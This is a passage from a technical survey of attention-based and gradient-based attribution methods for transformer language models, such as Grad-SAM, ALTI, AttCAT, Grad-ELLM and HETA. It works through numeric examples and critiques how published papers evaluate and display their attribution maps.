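The original weights evidently identify words that are useful for the task. The test is weaker evidence that they explain the LSTM's own predictions, because a different model made the predictions in the test.

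The two sides also disagreed about whether an explanation has to be unique. Jain and Wallace argued that if two sets of weights lead to the same output, neither can explain why the model produced it. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention can be an explanation without being the only one. Their reply works best when an explanation only has to be plausible. They accept that uniqueness is a meaningful requirement for faithfulness, and they write that their own results are a reason for caution in looking for one true account of a model's reasoning.

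Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether attention weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and reran only the final classifier. Removing the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, but in most texts it did not change the predicted class.

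They then removed weights in ranked order, highest first, until the class changed. Ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight often needed fewer removals than ranking by the weights themselves. Of the 16 recurrent or convolutional models that mixed words before attention, 10 showed this advantage on more than half of the texts. In all 16, the texts on which gradients needed fewer removals outnumbered those on which attention did by at least 1.6 to 1. In models without this mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better, which fits Jain and Wallace's results. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies here to some extent, because the model might never compute the rescaled weights either.

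Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, questioned the purpose of the debate. They argued that a developer who wants to know which input words mattered most can already use methods designed for that, such as input times gradient, integrated gradients and erasure. These follow the computation from the input words to the output, whereas attention describes one step in the middle. Convenience is a weak argument for attention, since computing a gradient takes only one extra backward pass. Bastings and Filippova also found it odd to judge attention by its agreement with gradients instead of using the gradients.

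This is a good argument against using attention for that purpose, but the alternatives can be inaccurate. In Arras and colleagues' test on GPT-2 small, input times gradient was no better than chance at finding a verb's subject. Bastings and Filippova note that input-based methods can be unreliable, and they still consider attention worth studying to understand what individual heads do.

The experiments in this dispute do not carry over directly to transformers, which have many attention layers joined by skip connections, but the evidence on transformers is not encouraging. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* tested BERT on filling gaps in sentences where one word determines the correct form, such as "pictures" in "The pictures of Martha ___ not disgust Anne". Raw attention gave that word less weight than random scores did. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) instructed a model not to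 use a certain word. The model's average attention to "Do not" was 0.006 both when it obeyed and when it failed, and its attention to the forbidden word was 0.012 when it obeyed and 0.011 when it failed. These values are averaged over heads, so they could hide a difference in a few of them.

### The size and direction of value vectors

An attention head adds up value vectors multiplied by their weights, so a large weight on a very short vector contributes little. Suppose "The" has a weight of 0.8 and a value vector of length 0.5, while "keys" has a weight of 0.2 and a value vector of length 4. Their contributions have lengths of 0.4 and 0.8, so "keys" contributes twice as much as "The" with a quarter of the weight.

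Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measure the length of the whole product:

contribution(i, j) = length of weight(i, j) × f(j)

Here f(j) is the value vector of token j after the head's output matrix has transformed it. In BERT, the separator token at the end of each passage receives very large attention weights but contributes little. Its larger weights tended to occur with shorter transformed vectors (rank correlation −0.69), which offset them. BERT also reduced the contribution of common words through shorter vectors rather than smaller weights.

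Length ignores direction, however. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, introduced ALTI, which measures how close each token's contribution T(j) is to the output y of the attention block. The block includes the skip connection and layer normalisation. With distances and lengths measured by the L1 norm, the score before rescaling is

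score(j) = max(0, length of y − distance from y to T(j))

ALTI rescales the scores to sum to 1 and combines the layers by multiplication, as rollout does. Suppose that "keys" and "to" each contribute (3, 0) and "cabinet" contributes (−3, 0), so that the output is (3, 0). All three contributions have the same length, so a norm-based measure ranks them equally. ALTI gives "keys" and "to" 0.5 each and "cabinet" zero, because the distance between the contribution of "cabinet" and the output is 6, which is greater than the output's length of 3. But without "cabinet" the output would be (6, 0), so a score of zero doesn't mean that the token had no effect.

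On BERT models that chose between singular and plural verbs, removing the words that ALTI ranked highest lowered the predicted class's probability by 0.37 on average, compared with 0.11 for rollout and 0.32 for the better version of integrated gradients. ALTI also beat the other methods on film and business reviews. Like rollout, it ignores the final classifier and gives the same map for every class. That may matter little with two classes, since a word that raises one class's probability lowers the other's, but it is a more serious limitation for a language model, which chooses among thousands of tokens.

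### Zeroing the value vectors

Value Zeroing, described earlier, zeroes one token's value vector and compares another token's output before and after. It takes the whole layer into account, including the feed-forward network that follows attention and can strengthen or weaken what attention brought in. ALTI and the norm-based measures leave this network out, but Value Zeroing needs a separate calculation for every token in every layer.

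In the BERT experiment on agreement, Value Zeroing scores, combined across layers by rollout, had a rank correlation of 0.26 with blank-out scores, compared with 0.19 for the norm-based measure, 0.17 for ALTI and −0.10 for raw attention. Value Zeroing did best, but its correlation was still weak. On one sentence, it gave its highest score to the subject, "pictures", while gradient methods highlighted "hat", a distractor. The attention-based maps mostly highlighted a special token at the start of the text.

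### Attention absorbed by the first token

Raw attention maps of left-to-right models often have one very dark cell at the first token. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) measured attention from the last token of 4,096-token texts. The first token often received more than half of that attention in every layer except the bottom two. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

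Softmax forces a head's attention weights to sum to 1, so the head must put weight somewhere even when no token is useful to it. The first token is a convenient place because every later position can attend to it. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) adds that attention never brings information from other tokens into the first token's vector. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's key points in nearly the same direction as later tokens' queries, which gives it a high weight. Its value vector is unusually small, so attending to it adds almost nothing to the head's output. According to *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026), the pattern does not depend on meaning and persists in sequences of random tokens.

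A simple correction is to drop the first token from the map and rescale the rest. If the weights for "The keys to the cabinet" are 0.70, 0.12, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.12, "keys" and "cabinet" rise to 0.40 each. This makes the map easier to read, but it assumes that the first token carries no information. *BOS Summary* (2026), a review of research on sinks, cites recent evidence that sinks hold global information that affects what a model writes. Norm-based measures avoid that assumption because they reduce the first token's score only to the extent that its value vector is small.

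## Methods that combine attention with gradients

Attention weights are the same whether the target word is "are" or "is", but gradients depend on which word's score is being explained. Attention-gradient methods therefore multiply each attention weight by the gradient of that score with respect to the weight. The weight measures how much one position draws on another, and the gradient shows whether a small increase in the weight would raise the target word's score.

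The output of an attention head is a sum of value vectors multiplied by their weights, so the gradient has a simple form:

gradient(i, j) = u(i) · value(j)

Here u(i) is the gradient of the explained score with respect to the head's output at position i. The gradient with respect to the attention weight is positive if the value vector of token j points in a direction that raises the score. It therefore depends on what the token contributed and on what the later layers do with that contribution, neither of which the weight itself reflects.

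Suppose the explained score is the lead of "are" over "is", and u at the last position is (2, −1). "Keys" has a weight of 0.2 and a value vector of (1, −1), while "cabinet" has a weight of 0.6 and a value vector of (0, 1). The gradients are 3 for "keys" and −1 for "cabinet", so multiplying each weight by its gradient gives 0.6 and −0.6. "Cabinet" is three times as important as "keys" by attention alone, but the products show effects of equal size in opposite directions.

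Each product of an attention weight and its gradient is a first-order estimate of how much the score would fall if that weight were zero, just as input times gradient estimates the effect of zeroing an embedding. The estimate assumes that each weight can change independently. But softmax makes the weights at each position sum to 1, so a head can attend more to "keys" only by attending less to other tokens. If every weight had a gradient of 3, all the products would be positive, yet moving attention from one token to another would not change the score. Attending more to a token raises the score only if the gradient for its weight is above the attention-weighted average gradient at that position.

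### Clipping the negative gradients

Barkan, Hauon and colleagues (2021), in *Grad-SAM*, set negative gradients to zero before multiplying:

score(j) = average over layers, heads and positions i of weight(i, j) × max(0, gradient(i, j))

A token gets a high score if other positions attend to it strongly and more attention to it would raise the explained score. The clipping is used because BERT has many attention weights close to zero with negative gradients, and Barkan and colleagues found that together these could cancel the few large positive terms.

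They tested each part of the formula on BERT models trained for classification. For SST film reviews, they masked the top-scored 20 percent of tokens and measured the drop in accuracy:

| What the method averages | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.113 |
| Gradients | 0.072 |
| Clipped gradients | 0.179 |
| Attention × gradients | 0.152 |
| Attention × clipped gradients (Grad-SAM) | 0.195 |

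Clipping made the largest difference, raising the figure for gradients from 0.072 to 0.179. Multiplying by attention then added only 0.016. On news articles, Grad-SAM's drop of 0.140 was smaller than the 0.177 for plain attention from the classification token, whose final vector BERT's classifier uses. So the choice of which position's attention to use can matter more than the gradients. These results are from 2021 and a small encoder, so they are mainly of historical interest for next-word prediction.

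Grad-SAM does not trace credit back through the layers. If a head in layer 10 attends to the position of "keys", the word "keys" gets the credit, although the vector there already contains information from other words. In a left-to-right model, the average may also favour early words, because all five positions can attend to "The" but only the last can attend to "cabinet". There is no need to choose a row of the attention table, because weights that cannot affect the next word have a gradient of zero. In the last layer, this is true of all weights outside the final row.

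A token's score has to be averaged over the positions that attend to it, not over the tokens it attends to. With raw attention, the second average would give every token the same score, because each row of the attention matrix sums to 1. Barkan and colleagues also exclude BERT's special tokens from the map because they argue that these tokens cannot be good explanations. This is a judgment about plausibility, since a model may still rely on them.

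### Tracing credit through the layers

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, start from attention rollout, which multiplies the attention tables of all layers. They object that rollout gives the same map for every class and often highlights irrelevant tokens. Their method replaces each layer's attention table with

Ā = I + average over heads of max(0, gradient × relevance)

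and multiplies the results in the same order as rollout:

C = Ā(L) × … × Ā(2) × Ā(1)

The method multiplies each attention weight's gradient by its relevance. This gives little influence to heads that hardly affect the explained score, whereas rollout counts all heads equally. As in rollout, the identity matrix I represents the skip connection.

The relevance comes from a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that passes credit only through positive contributions. Skip connections can make the relevance values very large. For example, if the two branches of a skip connection contribute 1,000 and −999, their sum is 1, and dividing a relevance of 1 in proportion gives the branches 1,000 and −999. These values add up correctly, but they can grow from layer to layer. Chefer and colleagues therefore rescale the two branches' totals by their absolute size, which gives each branch about 0.5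 here. This keeps the values small, but it gives positive relevance to the branch that reduced the output.

Soon afterwards, the same researchers dropped relevance propagation. In Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, the attention weight takes the place of its relevance:

Ā = average over heads of max(0, gradient × weight)

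R ← R + Ā × R

R starts as the identity matrix, and the second line runs once per layer, from the first to the last. This gives the same kind of product as before, with the identity now in the update instead of in Ā. The later rule is easier to implement because it needs only one forward pass and one ordinary backward pass, with no special backward rules for the other parts of the model.

Memory can be a bigger obstacle than time. Both rules use the full attention table of every head and its gradients. For a text of 4,096 tokens and a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, the tables take about 34 gigabytes at two bytes per number, and the gradients take the same amount again. The fast attention software in common use avoids storing these tables, so users have to switch it off.

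### Which row to read

The final table has one row per position. For BERT classifiers, Chefer and colleagues read the row of the classification token. For next-word prediction, as with raw attention, the relevant row is that of the word just before the target. For "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", this is the row of "cabinet". This holds even if the text already includes "are", because the row of "are" applies to the prediction of the word after it.

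Code written for BERT usually reads the first row, where the classification token is. That row is useless in a left-to-right model because the first token can attend only to itself and therefore gets all the attribution, whatever the target word is.

The identity matrix causes another problem. It adds 1 to every token's score for its own position. This does no harm in BERT, where the classification token is not one of the words in the map, but in a left-to-right model the last position belongs to a real word. Chefer and colleagues note that multiplying by gradients typically makes the other entries small. The row for "are" might therefore be:

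| | The | keys | to | the | cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row as computed | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.05 |
| Row without the identity | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

In the first row, "cabinet" gets the highest score almost automatically. Subtracting the identity matrix fixes this, but it also removes any credit for information that "cabinet" passed straight to the output through the skip connections. Neither version measures that contribution, because the 1 that the identity adds is the same for every sentence.

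Translation models with a separate encoder and decoder need another table linking each position in the translation to the words of the source text. The later rule builds this table from the attention between the encoder and decoder. It first rescales the credit each token received from other tokens to sum to 1, so that this credit counts as much as the token's influence on itself. Chefer and colleagues tested this design on object detection rather than translation. To explain a translated word, one would use the row for the decoder position that predicts it.

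### Integrating over attention weights

Saturation can affect gradients for attention weights as much as those for embeddings. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, therefore apply integrated gradients to the weights. They scale all the attention weights in one layer from zero up to their real values and average the gradients along the way:

score(i, j) = weight(i, j) × average gradient(i, j) as α goes from 0 to 1

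At α = 0, no token in that layer receives information from any other. Hao and colleagues used 20 steps and computed the scores one layer at a time, so a model with 12 layers needs 240 gradient calculations. These took about one second for a BERT model and a text of 128 tokens.

In one example, BERT classified whether two sentences contradicted each other. One head gave large attention weights to the separator token, but these had low attribution scores. The highest scores linked "don't" in the first sentence to "I know" in the second. That link looks sensible, and Hao and colleagues also tested the scores without relying on appearance. They inserted the highest-scoring word patterns into other texts. For pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, adding a single pattern to the first sentence cut accuracy from 82.87 to 0.8 percent. The scores evidently identified connections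 that strongly influence the model, although a pattern that misleads a model in new texts need not explain its correct predictions.

The method scores pairs of tokens in a single layer, so it doesn't directly score individual words. Hao and colleagues add the scores over heads and keep only links with at least 40 percent of the layer's highest score, except in the last layer. They then connect the links into a tree that ends at the classification token. The tree shows how words combine, but it can leave out a word that acts through many weak links.

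Completeness holds within each layer, since the scores sum to the change in output between zero attention and the real weights. But information can still reach the output when attention in one layer is zero. *Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection* (2026) objects that other heads and skip connections typically remain active, so the reference output varies between inputs and the scores are not directly comparable. Suppose "are" leads by 3.5 with zero attention in the last layer and by 4.0 with the real weights. The scores for that layer sum to only 0.5, because earlier layers had already brought most of the information about "keys" to the last position.

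### Using the vectors as well as the weights

Qiang, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *AttCAT*, argue that attention weights are inadequate without the size of the features they apply to. Their method combines the attention weights with each position's vectors and the gradients of those vectors. With h(i) for the vector at position i after a layer, and a(i) for the attention to that token averaged over heads, the score is

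score(i) = sum over layers of a(i) × [h(i) · gradient with respect to h(i)]

The part in brackets is input times gradient, computed at every layer instead of only at the embeddings. It can be negative, so AttCAT can show that a word counted against the target. AttCAT takes one forward and one backward pass.

*Contrast-CAT* (Han, Lee and Lee, 2025) gives an example in which BERT classified the review "It is very slow." as negative, but AttCAT did not highlight "slow". Han and colleagues attribute this failure to features in the vectors that are unrelated to the class. They therefore replace h(i) in the dot product with h(i) − r(i). Here r(i) is the vector at the same position in a reference text for which the model gives that class a probability below 0.001. In their tests, references from other classes produced better maps than references from the same class, which supports their explanation.

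Contrast-CAT makes a map for each of 30 reference texts. It then tests each map by removing the top-scored tokens one at a time, and keeps only the maps for which this lowers the class probability most. This can take hundreds of extra model runs for one short review. Because the method selects its maps with a removal test, good results in other removal tests are partly a product of that selection.

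AttCAT works poorly in the top layer of left-to-right models. The logits depend only on the last position in that layer, so every other token scores zero there. Many models also normalise the last vector again before computing the logits, so its dot product with its gradient is close to zero, for the same reason that LayerNorm disrupts input times gradient. Useful scores therefore have to come from lower layers, where AttCAT, like Grad-SAM, attributes each vector to the word at its position.

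### Grad-ELLM

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, designed Grad-ELLM for left-to-right models. It adapts Grad-ECLIP, a method for a model that matches images with text. Grad-ELLM uses only the attention output at the last position:

score(i) = max(0, w · [weight(i) × value(i)])

Here w is the gradient of the target word's logit with respect to that attention output. Huang and Chan justify the formula using the skip connections, which add each layer's attention output to the final vector. If the step from that vector to the logit is roughly linear, the logit splits into one part per layer, and each part splits into one contribution per token. The derivation leaves out what the feed-forward networks add, although w does reflect how the attention output affects later layers.

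Since w · value(i) is the gradient with respect to the attention weight, this is so far the familiar product of weight and gradient for the last row. The main difference is that Grad-ELLM does not use the real attention weights. It takes the similarity between the query and each key, before softmax, and rescales it to lie between 0 and 1:

weight(i) = (similarity(i) − lowest similarity) / (highest similarity − lowest similarity)

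For four tokens with similarities of 6, 4, 2 and 0, the two sets of weights are:

| Similarity | Softmax | Min-max scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.865 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.117 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.00 |

Huang and Chan argue that softmax makes the map too sparse. Tokens that resemble the most attended one probably contain similar information, and the rescaling makes them visible. But the model used the softmax weights, which gave the third token less than 2 percent of the head's attention, while its rescaled weight is a third of the highest. The map therefore partly shows what the head might have attended to instead. The token with the lowest similarity always scores zero, even if its value vector is very large.

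Huang and Chan's removal tests do not clearly favour the rescaling. The original softmax weights did somewhat better on average on Llama, and there was almost no difference on Mistral. Their main measures instead depend on how scores are spread over all the tokens, and they designed Grad-ELLM to produce a spread-out map.

Grad-ELLM also requires the user to choose the number of layers. Huang and Chan tried 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers and kept whichever scored best for each model and dataset on their faithfulness measures. This tuning gives Grad-ELLM an advantage over methods without such a setting, and someone explaining a single prediction would not know which number to use.

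Grad-ELLM took 0.32 seconds to produce a map for a film review on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 6.45 seconds for integrated gradients with 16 steps and 45.2 seconds for Value Zeroing. It needs only one row of each attention table, which avoids most of the memory problem.

### Second derivatives and masking

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* drops first derivatives altogether. Its argument is that a gradient can be zero even though a larger change to the input would affect the output. HETA combines three quantities for each token i:

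score(i) = M(i) × [β × S(i) + γ × D(i)]

M(i) measures the flow of attention from token i to the last position. S(i) is a sensitivity based on second derivatives, and D(i) is the KL divergence between the model's next-word distributions with and without token i. The weights β and γ are both 0.5 by default.

HETA computes M(i) with a form of rollout that counts only paths ending at the last position. It multiplies the result by the length of the token's transformed value vector, adds the products across all heads and layers, and rescales the totals to sum to 1. It includes the length because, as Kobayashi and colleagues argued, a large weight on a short vector contributes little.

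Multiplying by M(i) is meant to restrict credit to tokens that can influence the prediction, but in a left-to-right model every earlier token has some path to the last position. In practice, M(i) mostly reduces the scores of tokens with little attention flow. This can reverse a ranking measured directly by masking. Suppose masking "keys" changes the distribution by 0.8 and masking "The" changes it by 0.2, while their attention flows are 0.1 and 0.7. Leaving S aside, the products are 0.08 and 0.14, so "The" ranks first.

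In HETA's ablation, removing M lowered the results on every measure. But removing M and giving every token the same M also produced different results, even though the scores from these two versions differ only by a constant factor. The measures must therefore depend on something other than the relative scores, which weakens this evidence for M.

The second derivatives form a table called the Hessian, which records how each gradient changes as each input number changes. The table has about 6.6 million entries for five tokens with 512 numbers each, and about 69 billion for 512 tokens. HETA uses gradient calculations to find the product of the Hessian and each of a few random vectors of 1s and −1s, without building the table. The sensitivity S(i) is the L1 norm of the product, averaged over the random vectors.

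HETA's theory defines the sensitivity over all pairs of input numbers, including pairs from different tokens. But the estimate changes only token i's embedding and measures the response only in that token's gradient, so it misses interactions between tokens. For example, if the output is x₁x₂, with one number per token, each input's gradient depends only on the other input, so both estimated sensitivities are zero.

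Second derivatives also fail to solve the problem of flat regions. In HETA's example of a ReLU that is switched off, the second derivative is zero as well. In the same paper's smooth example, log(1 + exp(z)), the gradient at z = −5 is 0.0067 and the second derivative is almost as small, at 0.0066. The divergence D can detect an influence in such cases because masking a token is a large change rather than a tiny one. D is essentially an erasure score for the whole next-word distribution.

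HETA also takes the most computation of these methods. D needs a separate run of the model for each masked token, and S needs several second-derivative calculations per token. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the paper reports 455 seconds for 1,000 texts of 512 tokens, or less than half a second per text. But masking every token in turn, as the formula requires, would take at least five seconds per text on the single A100 chip used, even if the chip ran at peak speed and reused the computation for earlier tokens. The reported timing must therefore leave out some of the work or rely on a shortcut. To save time, the paper proposes approximating the Hessian, splitting long texts into overlapping windows, and using only the last six layers of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

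### Words that argue against the target word

The methods treat negative contributions differently:

| Method | Negative contributions | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-SAM | Clipped for each attention weight | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Chefer and colleagues, later rule | Clipped for each attention weight | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Self-attention attribution | Kept | 20 gradient calculations per layer |
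| AttCAT | Kept | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Grad-ELLM | Clipped for each token in each layer | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| HETA | Counted by size, without a sign | 1 run and several second-derivative calculations per token |

Clipping does more than hide words that oppose the target. It can also make them look helpful. Suppose that a layer has two heads, with these products of weight and gradient at the last position:

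| Token | Head 1 | Head 2 | Average | Average after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keys | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| cabinet | 0.3 | −0.8 | −0.25 | 0.15 |

On balance, "cabinet" counts against "are", but clipping each head separately removes the −0.8 and keeps the 0.3, so the two words appear equally helpful. Clipping after adding up the heads would give "cabinet" zero, which is less misleading but is also the score of a word with no influence. Grad-ELLM clips once per layer, so it can still remove a word's negative score in one layer and keep its positive score in another.

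A second map, made with the target word and the foil swapped, recovers the clipped evidence. It explains the lead of "is" over "are" instead of the lead of "are" over "is". Every gradient changes sign, so the contributions that the first map discarded appear in the second. For Grad-SAM, subtracting the second map from the first gives exactly the signed product of attention and gradient, because max(0, g) − max(0, −g) = g. The same is true for Grad-ELLM before any final rescaling. Subtraction does not give an exact result for Chefer and colleagues' rules, which multiply layers after clipping, but words that score higher in the second map than in the first are still likely to favour "is".

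Comparing the two maps side by side is probably better than only subtracting one from the other. The signed product did worse than Grad-SAM in Barkan and colleagues' test, and subtraction brings back the many small negative terms they wanted to remove.

HETA may show that "cabinet" mattered, but not whether it favoured "are" or "is", and swapping the two words does not help. M(i) depends on the last position but not on which word the model predicts there, and D(i) covers the whole distribution. Only S(i) depends on the target word, and reversing the sign of the explained score does not change the size of S(i).

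## Comparing maps of the same word by calculation and by eye

Attribution methods can disagree about a word even in a model small enough to work through by hand. A calculation with one attention head and three words is enough to show why. Papers more often print heatmaps side by side and let readers judge which looks right, but this is much weaker evidence.

### One attention head, worked by hand

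Suppose a model has a single attention head, and after "The keys to the cabinet" the head attends only to "keys", "cabinet" and "The". In this example, each word's value is a single number, the lead "are" would have over "is" if the head attended only to that word.

| Word | Attention | Value | Attention × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| keys | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| cabinet | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| The | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

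The lead is the sum of the last column, 0.35, so the model slightly prefers "are". The same numbers give all of these maps:

| Method | keys | cabinet | The | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.6 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Attention × clipped gradient | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Gradient for the scores before softmax | 0.53 | −0.425 | −0.105 | 0 |
| Fall in the lead without the word, attention fixed | 0.6 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.35 |
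| Fall in the lead without the word, attention renormalised | 0.6625 | −0.85 | −0.15 | −0.3375 |

Attention ranks "keys" last because it does not include the values. Attention times gradient does include them, because the gradient for each weight is the word's value, so each product is the word's term in the sum. Clipping then removes "cabinet", the only word that favoured "is".

In a real model, softmax prevents a weight from changing alone. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, derive the gradient for the scores that go into softmax, which in this example is

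gradient(j) = weight(j) × (value(j) − lead)

For "keys" this is 0.2 × (3 − 0.35) = 0.53. Raising the score for "keys" by 0.1 would raise the lead by about 0.05, because attention would shift to "keys" from the other two words. For "The" it is 0.3 × (0 − 0.35) = −0.105, because more attention to "The" means less for the other two words, which together favour "are". These gradients always sum to zero, because adding the same number to every score leaves the attention weights unchanged.

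The last two rows show the effect of removing a word entirely. With attention fixed, the word's value disappears but its weight is not redistributed to the other words. Removing "keys" this way lowers the lead by 0.6, from 0.35 to −0.25. With attention renormalised, the remaining weights grow until they sum to 1 again. Removing "cabinet" then gives "keys" a weight of 0.4 and raises the lead from 0.35 to 1.2.

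"The" scores zero in the rows where the attention weights stay fixed, because it adds nothing to the lead. It matters in the rows where attention can move, because it takes up 30 percent of the attention, and without it the lead would be 0.5. Both results are correct, since the fixed-weight rows measure what "The" contributed and the others measure what the head would have done without it.

Each word's renormalised fall is its softmax gradient divided by one minus its attention weight. For "keys", this is 0.53 / 0.8 = 0.6625. The division increases the value more for words with more attention, so the effect of removing "cabinet" is twice its gradient, while the effect of removing "keys" is only 1.25 times its gradient. This is why "cabinet" has the larger removal effect even though "keys" has the larger gradient.

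Two methods that both fix the attention weights can still produce different maps. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) also keeps the weights at their original values, and its method would start with shares of 0.6, −0.25 and 0. It then splits each share equally among the value, the key and the query. The value and key belong to the word that receives attention, but the query belongs to the last position, "cabinet". A third of the credit for "keys" therefore moves to "cabinet", and the scores become 0.4, −0.05 and 0. (This leaves out a correction for positive and negative terms that nearly cancel.) The equal split is a convention, although Chen and colleagues report that their results are stable under other choices.

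We cannot compute integrated gradients for this example because it does not fully specify how the attention scores and values depend on the embeddings. We know only that the entries would sum to 0.35 minus the lead at the reference input, because integrated gradients satisfies completeness.

Which of these maps is faithful depends on the change it is supposed to predict. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines faithfulness relative to a stated family of interventions and a tolerance. The scores must predict the effects of those interventions, and training must have prepared the model for the altered inputs. On the first condition, attention times gradient predicts the effect of removing a word exactly if attention is held fixed, but it is off by 0.6 for removing "cabinet" if attention is renormalised. The second condition counts against holding attention fixed, because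 the weights on the remaining words then sum to less than 1, which softmax never produces.

### Three published comparisons

Huang and Chan illustrate Grad-ELLM with film reviews that a language model labels "Positive" or "Negative". Coloured bars mark the tokens in each method's top 10 percent. In a negative review, Grad-ELLM marks the phrase "very little positive", while other methods tend to mark "positive" alone or tokens near it. Huang and Chan call the phrase crucial, because "positive" is misleading without the words before it.

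The main figure shows that Grad-ELLM gave the phrase high scores, but whether the model relied on the phrase is much less clear. The figure contains one sentence from a much longer review, and the full text is in an appendix. In a 300-token review, each method marks 30 tokens, so a method with few bars in this sentence may have marked equally good evidence elsewhere.

The map is also harder to interpret because Grad-ELLM explains only the logit of "Negative", and the word "positive" may raise the logits of both labels, as "cabinet" raised those of both verbs. A map of the "Negative" logit minus the "Positive" logit would separate a word's effect on the choice of label from any effect it has on both logits. Deleting "very little" from the review and running the model again would be a more direct test.

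Huang and Chan chose the examples for their own method and do not say how. For a second negative review, they mark the top 20 percent of tokens instead of the top 10. Grad-ELLM looks weaker in their deletion test on the same collection of reviews, where raw attention did better on both of the models in the main experiments. Huang and Chan also write that their study does not evaluate plausibility, yet this example persuades readers mainly because it looks plausible.

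*Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) compares integrated gradients, attention rollout and SHAP (a method based on Shapley values) on a DistilBERT model that classifies film reviews. The integrated gradients map highlights "wonderful" and "engaging", while the rollout map highlights the classification token and structural words. Kancharla concludes that integrated gradients has high faithfulness and that rollout is less reliable.

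But Kancharla defines faithfulness as how far the highlighted tokens correspond to features that "plausibly influence" the prediction, and judges this by eye, which measures plausibility instead. Rollout also gives the same map for both labels, so there is little reason to expect it to pick out praise. Kancharla's conclusion may still be right, since rollout also did worse than integrated gradients in Ferrando and colleagues' removal tests on BERT, but pictures of examples that Kancharla selected don't establish it. Kancharla acknowledges that the assessment is subjective and that intuitive explanations may not reflect the model's reasoning.

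Jantsch and colleagues use a review that calls a film "superb" but complains that one scene was too short. Layer-wise Target Propagation carries the output vector of the target word, here "Positive", backwards through the model in one pass. In the resulting map, red tokens support the target and blue tokens oppose it. They say that their map separates helpful from harmful words more precisely than the alternatives, which include last-layer attention. Attention weights are never negative, so a map of them cannot separate helpful from harmful words for any model. A mixed review suits a comparison of signed maps, but the reader still decides from the meaning of the text which words should be red.

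The same figure also shows four maps of this review made by the paper's own method with different settings, which control how much credit passes through queries, keys, values and the two branches of the feed-forward network. The maps highlight different words, and a reader cannot tell by looking which is the most faithful. In removal tests on such reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, these four settings scored between 26 and 40, compared with 38 for the default.

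None of the three papers gives a rule for choosing its examples, which seems to be common. *A matter of attitude* (2023), a study of maps for images, reports that earlier papers on such maps show a few examples without explaining how they were selected. If two methods are equally good and each looks better on half of all texts, the designers of either method can find about 50 texts that favour it among 100. Three texts drawn at random would all favour it only one time in eight.

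### How display choices change a map

The conversion from scores to colours can change which word stands out. Most software divides the scores in each map by the largest one, so the top word always gets the full colour. Scores of 0.6, −0.25 and 0 then look the same as scores of 0.006, −0.0025 and 0. Using a common scale for all methods would not help, because attention weights and changes in a logit have different units.

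One very large score also makes every other token look pale. If the start-of-text token scored 3, "keys" with 0.6 would have a fifth of the full colour. This is a realistic problem, since chat-template tokens received a large share of the attribution in Nguyen's experiment.

Some programs instead rescale each map so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. Scores of 0.6 for "keys", −0.25 for "cabinet" and 0 for "The" then become 1, 0 and 0.29. As a result, "The" has a visible colour although it contributed nothing, and "cabinet" is white although it counted against "are".

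Taking absolute values causes a different error. In the renormalised removal map, "cabinet" has the score with the largest magnitude, −0.85. Without the signs, it becomes the darkest word in a map for "are", although the model would prefer "are" more strongly if "cabinet" were removed.

A top-10-percent cut-off replaces each token's score with a mark or no mark. In a text of 20 tokens, it marks the two with the highest scores. If the three highest scores are 0.31, 0.30 and 0.29, the third token looks as unimportant as one that scored zero. The cut-off also hides large differences between marked tokens, so with scores of 0.90, 0.02 and 0.01, the first two look equally important.

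Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, measured how the number of marked tokens, k, affects agreement. They compared six methods on a DistilBERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. For every token that at least one method marked, they computed the share of methods that marked it, and averaged these shares. A larger k raised this average for pairs of methods with low or medium agreement.

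Part of that increase is automatic. With five words and k = 4, any two maps must share at least three words, so their agreement is at least (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5) / 5 = 0.8 even if they are unrelated.

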